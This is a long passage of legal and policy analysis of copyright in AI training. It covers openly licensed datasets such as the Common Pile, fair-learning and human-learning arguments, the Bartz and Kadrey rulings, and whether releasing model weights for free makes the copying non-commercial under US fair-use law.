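*The Common Pile v0.1* tested this in 2025. Its team, which included people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Ai2, collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including American government documents and court decisions, patents, Wikipedia, open-access research, code, books published before 1929 and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. The team accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that allow use for any purpose, so it left out works licensed only for non-commercial use. It also dropped sources whose licence labels it couldn't trust, because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant.

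To compare datasets, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, but a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, beat it on most. The Common Pile model did best on MMLU and ARC, which consist of exam and science questions, and much worse on tests of everyday common sense.

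The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training budget, including the original Llama 7B, on more than half of the tests, and was particularly strong at writing code. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2 7B. The team didn't have that much suitable text, so it ran the same mixture about twice, repeating some sources as many as 16 times. It thinks a better-planned run would have done better.

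Later work gives a mixed picture. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several datasets, some permissively licensed and some not. The Common Pile's training mixture fell short of the better web datasets. MixtureVitae, another permissively licensed collection, roughly matched FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, on the average of 11 tests after 300 billion tokens. The detail is less flattering:

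| Test | MixtureVitae | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (four choices) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CommonSenseQA (five choices) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Average of the other nine | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score about 0.25 on MMLU and 0.20 on CommonSenseQA, so the FineWeb-Edu model had barely learned to do either test. According to *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, both tests are sensitive to training text that resembles instructions, and they account for almost all of MixtureVitae's relative gain. The study concludes that licensing status alone doesn't predict how well a model will perform, and that the mixture, the filtering and the amount of text also matter.

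Far less openly licensed text is available in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. A developer would have to go through it more than six times to train on as many tokens as even the smaller Comma run used.

### What the results say about frontier models

The Comma models show that a developer can build a useful small model without unlicensed text and match what companies achieved with such text in 2023. Anyone who released a comparable model trained on pirated books therefore can't argue that the books were necessary.

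The experiments provide much less evidence about the most capable models. For reference, the Common Pile team included Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat Comma on most tests. Alibaba used 18 to 36 times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of open licensing from the effect of quantity. The two are linked in practice, though, because the team was already repeating its sources at 2 trillion tokens. All of these models are also much smaller than the largest open-weight ones, such as Muse Spark Open. The results don't show whether openly licensed text could support a model like that.

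Such a model would not satisfy everyone who thinks consent is owed either, because authors who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. Most of these licences also require credit, and researchers still have no reliable way to trace a model's answer to the works that influenced it.

The gaps in the Common Pile suggest a possible compromise. Models trained on it were weakest on everyday common sense, and the team notes that it has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport. Some of this missing material is probably close to the casual web writing that the Authors Guild says companies needn't license, and adding it seems a more obvious remedy than adding novels. A developer could add that kind of writing to an openly licensed collection and pay for the books it wanted. None of these experiments tried this, and bloggers might not agree with the Guild that companies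 can use such writing without a license.

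## The view that training is fair on any terms, and the comparison with human learning

Unlike people who want developers to compensate authors or ask their permission first, a third group denies that training takes anything from the author. They argue that a model draws ideas, facts and patterns of language from a book, and that copyright has never given authors control of those. They therefore consider training fair whether the developer sells the model, keeps it private or gives it away. Publishing the weights may be generous, but they don't think the developer owes it to authors.

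Supporters often explain this view by comparing a model to a person who reads. Critics have attacked the comparison with some success, but the view doesn't depend on it.

### Fair learning

The standard statement of the view is Lemley and Casey's *Fair Learning* (2021), a law review article that predates ChatGPT. It starts from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts expressed. A person can learn those ideas by reading, but a computer has to copy the whole work first, including the protected parts. Lemley and Casey give the example of a self-driving car that learns from photographs of streets. The training is meant to capture what a stop sign looks like, not the photographer's lighting or composition. A photographer who could forbid the copying would be using a copyright in the lighting to control access to a fact about stop signs.

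They therefore want courts to presume a fair purpose whenever a developer copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts, even if the work is a novel or the developer copies all of it. Market harm would outweigh that purpose only if the use directly interfered with the work's core market, and the loss of a possible training fee would not be enough. One precedent they cite is Sega v. Accolade, in which a federal appeals court found it fair for a games company to copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

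Lemley and Casey think the main question is whether the value the developer gets from a work comes from the part that belongs to the public. Other scholars had focused on who does the copying. By Lemley and Casey's test, it makes little difference whether a non-profit gives the model away or Google sells it.

"Fair Learning" acknowledges a limit to its test. It says fair use becomes a much "tougher" question when a developer trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande, because the developer then wants her expression, and the output may compete with her songs. In 2021 the paper could treat this as the exception, but a general-purpose language model now does some tasks that draw on particular authors' expression and some that don't. It can correct the grammar of an email, which it could have learned from almost any well-written text, and it can write a detective story, for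 which the developer wants the choices that detective novelists made. The paper's argument easily covers training for the first task but leaves the second open, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can't restrict users to tasks like the first.

AI companies usually make a broader claim, that training is a "non-expressive use" of books. Google told the Copyright Office that training takes works apart to model "mathematically how language works". The U.S. Copyright Office called this argument mistaken. Models train on passages that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so they absorb how authors choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. Expression in language consists of this choice and arrangement. Even Judge William Alsup, who found Anthropic's training fair, accepted that the company wanted the authors' books "for their expressive qualities",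 according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, traces part of the disagreement to the word "expression", which people use in three senses:

- **Constitutive expression** is the author's choices of words and structure. Models make use of these, so in this sense training is expressive.
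- **Actionable expression** is wording that would infringe if it turned up in someone else's work. Models rarely reproduce it, but neither do people who learn from books, so an exemption on this ground would have to cover all learning.
- **Felt expression** is the pleasure or emotion a work produces in its audience. A model feels nothing, so in this sense training is non-expressive and human reading is not.

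Only the third sense separates a model from a student, and Brauneis doesn't think it should matter in law, because copyright protects what people learn from books as well as the pleasure they take in them. Japan's legislature chose differently in Article 30-4 of its copyright law, which permits some uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments in a work.

### Whether a duty to license would hurt open developers most

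Like Techdirt, Lemley and Casey think developers can't realistically ask millions of rightsholders for permission. They add that most photographs carry no record of who owns them, and that an American court can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed. They argue that a duty to license would stop the training, or leave it to companies like Google and Facebook that had already collected the data for other reasons, rather than get authors paid. The Electronic Frontier Foundation agrees that broad licensing duties could favour the largest companies over small developers. In its review of 2025, it adds that expanding copyright won't protect jobs from automation.

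Developers that publish their weights also have no sales of the model from which to pay royalties, and they can't count how often people use it, so they couldn't agree to pay a publisher per use. A fixed fee would avoid the counting, but a university group may not have the money. Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, cites the scholar Edward Lee's point that even buying and scanning the books, which cost Anthropic "many millions of dollars", favours rich companies over start-ups and university researchers.

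But not all open developers are small. Meta first explored licensing books, with budgets that reportedly reached $100 million. Bruni says the talks failed because publishers lacked the necessary rights, which different parties held in different regions. Meta gave up after finding that LibGen, a pirate library, already had most of the same books. This supports Lemley and Casey's point that licensing is hard, but it doesn't suggest that Meta couldn't afford licences. More publishers have since signed licensing deals, and Bruni thinks courts should now give the licensing market more weight.

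The claim is most convincing for a small group that wants to match the leading models and publish the result. One with more modest aims can train on openly licensed text, as the Comma team did. The cost of licensing is a reason not to require it, but it doesn't show that authors have lost nothing.

### The comparison with a human reader

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that AI should be allowed to read the internet and learn as people do. President Trump said in 2025 that people who gain knowledge from a book haven't violated copyright. Bruni quotes both. Written out in full, the argument runs:

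1. People learn to write by reading other people's books.
2. Copyright doesn't stop them, and it doesn't reach what they later write unless they copy an author's expression.
3. Training a model is the same kind of activity in every way that matters to copyright.
4. So copyright shouldn't stop training either, and courts should look only at what the model produces.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Unlike reading a book, training on one requires making several copies, so anyone who accepts this step has to treat the copies as a technicality. Bruni objects that making copies is what copyright regulates, and that the comparison with human learning draws attention away from it. She points to Capitol Records v. ReDigi, in which a company let people resell music files they had bought from iTunes, as they might resell a CD. The court ruled against ReDigi because sending a file creates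 a new copy, even if the customer feels they are handing over the old one. The case is good evidence that courts take digital copies seriously, but weaker evidence about fair use, because ReDigi's customers received whole songs, whereas people who use a language model don't normally receive the books it was trained on.

Brauneis has a different worry about the third step. People value learning because it helps the learner live well, but training a computer doesn't help the computer. The model's users may benefit a great deal, and he thinks policy should take that into account. But a developer then has to argue from those benefits and can't rely on the sympathy people have for students.

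The comparison with human learning is also hard to reconcile with the claim that training is non-expressive, so a developer's lawyers need some care to use both arguments. A model feels nothing when it processes a novel, and this is the only sense in which training is non-expressive but human reading isn't. Brauneis points out that the more a developer relies on this difference, the less training resembles reading.

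### Students still have to get hold of the book

The Copyright Office also disputes the second step, because fair use doesn't excuse everything people do in order to learn. A student can't copy every book in the library to educate herself. She has to buy or borrow lawful copies. Brauneis makes the same point with a novel by Rachel Louise Snyder, one of the authors suing OpenAI and Meta. He couldn't lawfully photocopy the library's copy to study at home, even if he truthfully swore that nothing he wrote would ever resemble it.

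Universities don't get a general exemption either. Three academic publishers sued Georgia State University over 48 excerpts it had copied for students, and the court found 37 of them fair and 11 not. One of the 11 was two chapters of C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite*, an eighth of the book. Brauneis also responds to a defender of AI training who wrote that New York Times journalists hadn't paid the Hemingway estate for learning to write short sentences. He says some of them almost certainly had, by buying one of Hemingway's novels.

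These examples show that a learner has to obtain each book lawfully, which often means paying for one copy, but not that the learner owes a further fee for learning from it. A developer that buys every book has done roughly what the learner must do, although it still makes digital copies to train on. Alsup drew a similar line, writing that people may have to pay to get hold of a text, but that charging them each time they later drew on it "would be unthinkable". The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes this passage and objects that people pay for books, concert tickets and subscriptions all the time. But those payments are for access, which Alsup had already said people may have to pay for.

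Lemley and Casey concede that it might seem unfair for people to pay for works when machines don't, but they would respond by giving people more freedom. Their example is American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, in which a court ruled against company scientists who photocopied journal articles to use in the laboratory. The scientists wanted the data, not the prose, so the copying looks to Lemley and Casey like fair learning. Brauneis thinks that an exemption for all learning would radically expand fair use, and much of this disagreement doesn't depend on the existence of language models.

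### Speed, memory and scale

The Copyright Office's other objection would apply even to a developer that had bought every book. The Office argues that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, while developers make perfect copies, analyse them almost instantly, and produce a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale. Brauneis calculates that a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 76,000 years to read the 10 trillion words reportedly used to train GPT-4.

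Brauneis also explains why scale might matter in law. Copyright regulates making and selling copies much more strictly than showing or performing a work, and it leaves private performances alone. He thinks this makes sense largely because people forget. Someone who has heard a song once can't analyse it closely or replay it from memory, so they may still want a copy. If everyone had a near-perfect memory, hearing the song would be almost as good as owning it, and the law would probably be quite different. The law already treats on-demand streaming more strictly than radio-style streaming, because a listener who can replay any song at will has something close to a copy. He argues that training algorithms do things people could only do with copies, so developers shouldn't benefit from a freedom that depends on human limits.

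In a passage the Copyright Alliance quotes, Newton-Rex says that everyone who wrote a book knew other people would learn from it, so human learning was "priced in". They didn't expect AI systems to learn from their books and then produce competing work at scale. This probably explains why so many authors find the comparison with human learning insulting. But writers of older books didn't expect search engines either, and an American court allowed Google to scan more than 20 million books to build one. No person could have read that many books, so superhuman scale alone can't make copying unfair. It helped Google's case that users saw only short snippets, which couldn't replace a book. Scale seems to matter mainly because of what the system puts on the market.

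Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, objects to the vocabulary as well as the comparison. A former general counsel of the Copyright Office, she argues that words such as "learn", "memorize" and "hallucinate" lead people to credit software with human understanding. They also suggest that a trained model no longer depends on the books, when in her view the books remain encoded in it. (She admits that the words are now so common that she can't easily avoid them herself.)

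Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites an experiment in which a model trained on text saying that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel in space couldn't answer when asked who the first woman in space was. She concludes from this and similar findings that models can't generalise beyond their training data, but current models can. Her copyright argument doesn't need that claim, because it depends on what the weights retain of a book and how the developer uses it. A model that generalises well could still retain much of a book.

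### Alsup and Chhabria on teaching children to write

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took opposite views of the comparison with human learning within two days. Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* in Bartz v. Anthropic describes Claude as "mimicking human reading and writing". IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025) quotes his remark that Anthropic's models trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer". The authors suing Anthropic had argued that computers shouldn't be allowed to do what people do, and complained of a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that training schoolchildren to write well could also produce an explosion of competing works, and that copyright isn't concerned with that kind of competition.

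Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Alsup's comparison in Kadrey v. Meta, calling it an "inapt analogy". Teaching children to write, he said, is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. He thought Alsup had used the comparison to dismiss the most important of the four fair-use factors, the effect on the market.

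Chhabria has the stronger argument here. A teacher with thirty pupils might produce a few writers, who will work slowly and buy other people's books throughout their lives. The schoolroom example shows that copyright doesn't protect an author against a rival who learned from her work and copied none of her expression, but not that the situation is the same when the rival is a product that never stops writing. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that on the evidence so far AI tends to enhance people's efforts to research, learn and create more than it replaces them. If that is right, the harm Chhabria worries about may not happen, but that wouldn't make the comparison with schoolchildren any stronger.

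Chhabria rejected the comparison but still didn't rule for the authors, and at one point the rejection helped Meta. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reproduces his account of training as word prediction, repeated billions or trillions of times. "This is not how a human reads a book," he wrote. The Copyright Alliance quotes the line against developers. In the opinion, though, he goes on to say that Meta's purpose in copying the books was different from reading them, because Meta was building a tool that anyone can use for research, brainstorming or their own writing.

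### What is left without the comparison

Bruni concludes that courts should abandon the comparison with human learning. Without it, developers could still argue that training has a transformative purpose. The Copyright Office rejected both the comparison and the claim of non-expressive use, but still found that training a general-purpose model on large and varied data "will often be transformative". It contrasts copies of Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep* with a model that can translate emails, correct grammar and answer questions about twentieth-century literature. The model does something the novel doesn't, whether or not training resembles a person reading Chandler. The core of fair learning would also remain, because it rests on the rule that copyright doesn't protect ideas.

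If training were simply reading, it would always be fair. The argument from purpose gives developers a less general defence, because its strength varies from case to case. The Copyright Office views training more favourably when it is for research, or for a closed system that does something unlike the original works, than when a developer trains an image model further on a popular animated series to generate its characters. Effective restrictions on output can also help a developer, because a model that refuses to write fiction is less able to serve the purpose of a novel.

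That counts against the view that release terms are irrelevant. The terms can't change what the developer copied, but they are evidence of why it copied the books. The developer of a hosted model can show a court its filters and the uses it permits. A developer that publishes its weights under the MIT licence has allowed every use, including writing novels for sale, and has let users remove the filters. On the other hand, a release intended for researchers looks more transformative than a commercial writing service.

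Critics could make the same case even if a model learned exactly as a child does. The developer would still have copied the books, possibly from a pirate site, without asking authors who wanted to be asked. The model could also still write more novels in a week than the child will in a lifetime.

Critics also use loaded comparisons. One artist told the Copyright Office that the art they had posted online could "be stolen at any time", but copying, unlike theft, leaves the owner with the original. Another commenter called training "just a more sophisticated form of compression". That fits a passage the model has memorised, but people compress files in order to get the whole file back, and a model can't usually reproduce a whole book. The Copyright Alliance says that Kadrey describes text being "copied, spliced, paired, and cobbled" together, which makes a model sound like a collage. The passage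 the Alliance draws on describes removing a word and predicting it, not splicing or pasting. All three comparisons suggest that the author's work remains inside the model, while "learning" suggests that only the ideas do. Researchers can measure how much a particular model has retained.

### Whether a name and a persona make a difference

Developers also decide how to present a finished model. They can offer a bare text predictor, which continues whatever passage it receives, or an assistant with a name and a personality, which they sell as a companion or a writer. A novelist whose books were used to train both could reasonably dislike the assistant more, but it is less clear that developers do her a greater wrong by offering it.

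The argument that a model's presentation changes the assessment begins with purpose. The Copyright Office says that a use is at best modestly transformative when a developer trains on a specific type of work to produce content that appeals to a particular audience, as the originals do. Lemley and Casey have similar doubts about a system designed to write pop songs in the style of Taylor Swift. If a company advertises its model as a novelist, that is good evidence that it wants novelists' readers. Offering a sentence-completion tool in a word processor is much weaker evidence. A persona might also help the model compete. Bruni reports that Chhabria thought a reader who wants a book by Sarah Silverman is unlikely to accept a machine's imitation, because the author's identity is part of what she sells. An AI "author" with a name and a following could weaken that advantage, although this is speculation.

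Other critics worry about how personas affect public debate. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom the Copyright Alliance quotes, says it is dangerous to "fall for the trick that these tech products are people", and expects dystopia if the law treats them as such. Charlesworth accuses AI companies of using human-sounding language to encourage the belief that their machines learn and create as people do. If she is right, a friendly assistant may make voters and judges more receptive to the comparison between a model and a human reader. That would harm authors indirectly, though the more direct harm would be to users who misunderstand what they are talking to.

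Presentation arguably makes no difference, because the developer copied the same books however it presents the model. Removing the assistant's name doesn't undo the copying or reduce what the model can write. EFF's defense of training also implies that presentation doesn't matter, since it covers training and learning "by anyone" and gives no reason to treat a companion differently. A bare predictor may even be worse for authors, because it hasn't been trained to refuse requests for extracts from copyrighted works, as the Copyright Office notes an assistant can be.

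Open release makes the distinction harder to maintain. A developer can publish a nameless predictor with a sober description of its uses, but anyone who downloads it can give it a name and a life story and charge a monthly fee for it. The developer's restraint is some evidence of its own intentions, but it does little to protect authors from how other people use the model.

The rulings in Bartz and Kadrey did not depend on how the developer presented its model. On the arguments alone, how people use a model should matter much more than whether it has a name. A program that generates romance novels competes with romance novelists even if it has no name, while a chatty assistant called Max that reconciles bank statements does not.

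## Whether giving a model away makes the copying non-commercial in US law

American courts have ruled on free copies of other people's work for decades, mostly in cases about churches, libraries and technical standards. They disagree about what counts as a gain, and so about when a free copy is commercial under the first fair-use factor. In the best-known recent case, the court agreed with an online library that its copying was non-commercial but still decided all four factors against it.

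### Profit without paying the customary price

The test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises. Former President Gerald Ford had sold Harper & Row the right to publish his memoirs, and Time magazine had agreed to pay for the exclusive right to print excerpts before the book came out. The Nation, a political magazine, obtained the manuscript without permission. It ran a 2,250-word article that copied at least 300 words verbatim from the manuscript, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Harper & Row Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises*. Time then cancelled its excerpts and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed.

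The Nation argued that it was reporting news, so its purpose wasn't purely commercial. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that the test is whether the user stands to profit from exploiting the work "without paying the customary price", not whether money was the only motive. Time had been willing to pay for Ford's account of pardoning Nixon, and The Nation had used the same material without paying.

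A charity's use of a work can therefore be commercial even if its motives are admirable, and a company's use can be non-commercial if the company gains nothing from the copying.

"Customary price" is awkward to apply to training. The price of the excerpts in Harper & Row was clear because Time had signed a contract for them. A developer could say the customary price of a book is the price of a copy, which Anthropic paid for many of the books in Bartz. Authors would say it is the fee for a licence to train, which hardly anyone paid until recently. Now that HarperCollins and other publishers have sold such licences, a court could more easily find that a customary price exists, though the developer would answer that fair use requires no permission.

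The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that The Nation had served the public. It wrote, "Any copyright infringer may claim to benefit the public by increasing public access". This weakens the argument that releasing a model for free makes up for the copying. Free release also doesn't change how a developer got the training data, and the Court counted The Nation's knowing use of a stolen manuscript against it. The U.S. Copyright Office relies partly on this case when it says that knowingly training on pirated books should weigh against a developer, though not decisively.

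### Cases that found a gain without sales

In A&M Records v. Napster (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that people who swapped music files through Napster were using the music commercially. Nobody paid for the files, but users were getting for free what they would ordinarily have had to buy. This reasoning applies to a language model only if users can get the books it was trained on out of it, because someone who downloads Llama to summarise meetings isn't getting a book they would otherwise have had to buy.

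The same court had found a different kind of gain a year earlier, in Worldwide Church of God v. Philadelphia Church of God. A breakaway church had reprinted a book whose copyright belonged to the church it had left, and given the copies away. The judges thought the breakaway church "unquestionably" profited, because the book attracted new members who helped it grow.

In Society of the Holy Transfiguration Monastery v. Gregory (2012), the First Circuit went further. An archbishop had put a monastery's translations of religious texts on his website. The court said he profited even if he made no money from them, because profit in this sense was "not limited simply to dollars and coins". It said he benefited by being able to offer the texts to Orthodox believers free of charge, and stood to gain some recognition in the religious community.

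The church case is probably more worrying than the archbishop's for a company that releases its weights. A free model attracts programmers, who build products around it and may later become paying customers, much as the free book attracted members. If gaining recognition is enough to make copying commercial, the archbishop's case could cover almost every release, since even a graduate student who publishes a good model gains recognition.

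### Cases that found no commercial use

Other courts have been reluctant to treat such benefits as profit. Public.Resource.Org is a non-profit that posts legal materials online, including technical standards that governments have written into law. ASTM and two other organisations that develop and sell standards sued it, arguing that the free copies were commercial because they helped Public Resource raise money. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said that this hardly made the use commercial. In 2023 it held that posting the standards was fair use where governments had made them part of the law.

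The fullest discussion of free distribution is in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, a 2024 ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, scans printed books and lends the scans online for free. It hosted more than 3.2 million scans of copyrighted books, and its 5.9 million users borrowed about 70,000 a day. It normally lent no more copies of a book at once than it and its partner libraries owned in print. For twelve weeks in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had closed libraries, it let up to 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. Hachette and three other large publishers sued over 127 books, all of which were on sale as e-books.

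The trial judge thought the lending was commercial because the Archive asked for donations on its website and received a share of the price when a reader clicked a button and bought a used copy from the bookseller Better World Books.

The Second Circuit disagreed with him on both points. Nearly every page of the Archive's website carries a donation link, so the donations had no special connection with the lending. The bookseller's payments were also too remote from the copying. The court compared them with an earlier case in which Bloomberg posted a recording of a conference call held by the watchmaker Swatch. Only Bloomberg's subscribers could listen, but they were paying for a large financial service, and one recording hardly affected its value. TVEyes, by contrast, charged its customers for a searchable database of television programmes that it had recorded without permission, so it profited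 directly from the copying.

The publishers also argued that the Archive gained in other ways, such as by advancing its mission. The court accepted that a person can profit without earning money, as it had said in Weissmann v. Freeman, where a scholar presented a colleague's unpublished article as his own and stood to win credit for work he hadn't done. But the Archive didn't claim to have written the books it copied. It got only the general benefits that most legitimate users of other people's work get, and if those counted, almost everything a non-profit did to build its reputation would be commercial. The Second Circuit's rule is hard to reconcile with the archbishop's case, where some recognition was enough, but it is the better rule.

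The Archive still lost the case. Although its use was non-commercial, the court held that the first factor favoured the publishers because the scans weren't transformative. People used them to read the books, which is what the publishers' own editions are for. The Archive said that scanning made lending more efficient, but the publishers' e-books already offered the same convenience. The second factor also favoured the publishers, because even the non-fiction books contained the authors' own expression, and so did the third, because the Archive gave the public whole books.

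On the fourth factor, the Archive relied on two economists. One found that library e-book loans of the 127 titles fell after the pandemic programme ended, although they should have risen if the Archive had been taking borrowers from libraries. The court answered that public places were reopening that summer and demand for e-books was falling anyway. The other found no harm to the Amazon sales rankings of the printed editions, which the court considered a poor guide to revenue and no guide to e-books. The publishers offered no figures of their own and didn't need to, because a defendant who claims fair use has to prove it, and because the court wrote that "at least in this context, it is difficult to compete with free" and thought it self-evident that the practice would damage sales if it became widespread.

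Unlike the Archive's users, a language model's users don't normally receive the books, and this difference matters more than price. If a court finds the training transformative, free release can strengthen the developer's already fairly good case. If the model mostly gives readers a substitute for the books, Hachette suggests that giving it away won't make the copying fair use and may increase the harm to authors.

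### A free service with a paid tier

The Archive charged nobody, but many companies that publish weights also sell something. The appeal ruling closest to these companies' position concerns UpCodes, a for-profit start-up that runs a website of building codes. Anyone who opens an account can read ten of ASTM's standards for steel and aluminium there for free. Subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarking, annotation and AI tools. ASTM, which gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, asked a court to stop UpCodes from posting the ten standards while their dispute continued.

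The trial judge refused and described the use as "largely noncommercial". In April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the refusal. But Judge Restrepo (2026), in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, wrote that commerciality did little to help either side. UpCodes was a business and, as a matter of common sense, the free standards probably brought it some customers. But subscribers paid for the company's own tools, not the standards, and the evidence didn't show how much the copying added to sales. The court thought the use transformative because UpCodes publishes the standards as law, including versions that ASTM has since replaced. It ruled only that UpCodes was likely to succeed, so a fuller record could still change the result.

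*Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?*, an article on the copyright blog Copyhype, argues that the court confused "free to the user" with "noncommercial". Online companies often give something away to win an audience, collect data or gain market share. The article proposes asking instead whether the defendant used the copyrighted work as an input into a larger profit-seeking business.

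This fairly describes how many technology companies work, including those that release models, but as a legal test it would make nearly all copying by companies commercial. Bloomberg's recording would be commercial even though hardly anyone subscribed to Bloomberg to hear it. Courts look for a reasonably direct link between the copying and the money because a company can use a work without making much from it.

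UpCodes offers AI developers only limited support. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* says the ruling is "not a green light for AI training", since giving people access to the law is a much narrower purpose than training a commercial model on creative works. At a June 2026 hearing in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Ross, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's material, argued that UpCodes required the court to find fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) ruled against Ross that September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

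### The Copyright Office on open weights

The U.S. Copyright Office discussed free models in its May 2025 report on AI training. The report first separates the steps, since one organisation may assemble a dataset, another may train a model on it, and a third may build the weights into a product. Each step may or may not be commercial, and an organisation's legal status doesn't by itself determine whether its work is commercial.

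The report describes, as an example, a company with a substantial research arm that trains a model to try out a new design, publishes a paper about it and doesn't commercialise the model. The company might also release the weights to the public and leave others to build products with them. It could still benefit indirectly, but the Office thinks the link between the copying and any gain "may be too attenuated to render the use commercial", citing Hachette and the Bloomberg case.

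According to a footnote, however, a company that publishes its weights may still be making a commercial use if it puts the model into its own paid products or requires large commercial users to get a licence. DeepSeek sells a hosted version of V4. Meta and Moonshot AI require separate licences from some large companies. The lenient example fits a laboratory experiment much better than it fits any of these cases.

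The Office issued the report as a "pre-publication version" and said it expected no substantive changes in the final one. The report doesn't bind courts, and the Office describes it as a framework that takes no position on particular cases. When Restrepo discussed commerciality in UpCodes eleven months later, he relied on earlier cases and didn't mention the report. Its passage on open weights is best read as a careful prediction, based on those cases, of how courts will rule.

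### Data laundering

Separating the steps creates an opportunity for abuse. In comments that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, the Copyright Alliance describes private companies that pay universities or non-profits to build datasets, and sometimes models, "under the guise of supporting noncommercial research activities", and then use the results in their own products. The News/Media Alliance complained of this data laundering, and Universal Music and trade associations for record labels, music publishers and book publishers made similar complaints to the Office.

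These groups all have an interest in making developers pay, but others share their worry. Katherine Lee and her co-authors, who also wrote to the Office, suggested that whether a dataset is commercial may depend on how people other than its creator use it, especially if a company that trains on it also helped fund it.

The American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that the source of funding currently plays no meaningful role in fair use law. The Digital Media Licensing Association also thought the source of funding shouldn't make much difference, because technology companies fund a great deal of ordinary research. It conceded this even though its members license images and would like developers to buy licences.

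The Office said that the financial relationships between the parties are relevant to whether a transfer of data or weights hides a commercial benefit, though it didn't say that corporate funding makes research commercial. Suppose a university copies books into a dataset and publishes it, and a company it has never dealt with downloads the dataset and trains a chatbot. The university gains nothing from the chatbot, so the company's profits are weak evidence of why the university copied the books. If the company had instead paid for the dataset, chosen the books and planned the chatbot from the start, the university would have done the company's copying for it, and the company would stand to profit just as if its own staff had done the work.

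Tracing payments won't close the loophole that Atkinson describes, because a company can wait for a research institute to release a model and never pay the institute. The Association of American Publishers told the Office that a developer's non-commercial status doesn't reduce the harm to copyright owners once businesses are using the model. That may well be right, but harm to the market for the books belongs under the fourth factor and doesn't show that the institute made a profit.

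### Four releases compared

Suppose four developers train similar models on the same unlicensed books. The first is a university that publishes its weights under Apache 2.0, charges nobody and has no corporate funding for the work. It has the best claim to non-commercial use. Its reputation will improve, but under Hachette that isn't profit. The claim would be harder to make for a university in Boston than for one in New York, because trial courts in Boston have to follow the First Circuit's ruling about the archbishop.

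If a bank sells a product built on the university's model, the Office's approach suggests that the bank's profits should count against the university only if the university shares in them or trained the model for the bank's benefit. The bank itself is plainly making money, but it has copied the weights and not the books, so authors suing the bank would first have to show that the weights contain some of their work.

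The second developer is a company that publishes its weights under the MIT licence and sells a hosted service, as DeepSeek does. It could cite UpCodes and argue that customers can have the model for free and pay only to use its computers. But UpCodes' subscribers were paying for bookmarks and similar tools, which UpCodes didn't make from ASTM's standards. Customers of a hosted model are paying for the model's answers, and the developer copied the books to produce a model that could give them. That makes its case closer to that of TVEyes, which charged for its database.

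The company might also rely on the Bloomberg case and argue that one novel adds almost nothing to the value of its service. This argument is good against one novelist, but not against a large group of authors suing together, because their books as a whole may add a lot. A court would probably call the use commercial, but it might not give that finding much weight, since courts have been more forgiving where the copying was only an intermediate step, as in Sega v. Accolade.

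The third developer charges only large companies that resell access, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. The case for calling this commercial is even stronger, because the developer is charging for the weights themselves. Free use by everyone else doesn't help the developer's case much, since it is partly how a model becomes popular enough for a cloud company to want it. The developer doesn't need to have signed a paying customer, because the test is whether it stands to profit. Judge Chhabria treated Meta's use as commercial in Kadrey even though Llama was free to download.

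The fourth developer is a charity that publishes its weights and sells subscriptions to a chat service. The U.S. Copyright Office says that selling subscriptions or licences is commercial whatever an organisation's structure or charitable goals. The Office makes no exception for fees that only cover computing costs, so the charity would do better to argue that the free weights and the paid service are separate uses, and that only the second is commercial. A court would then have to decide which use the charity had in mind when it copied the books.

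Because commerciality depends on the use and not the user, a rich company that publishes an experimental model and never sells anything based on it could have a stronger claim to non-commercial use than a charity that charges ten dollars a month to keep its servers running. This may seem odd, and it is a reason not to treat commerciality as a measure of how deserving a developer is.

### How much commerciality counts after Warhol

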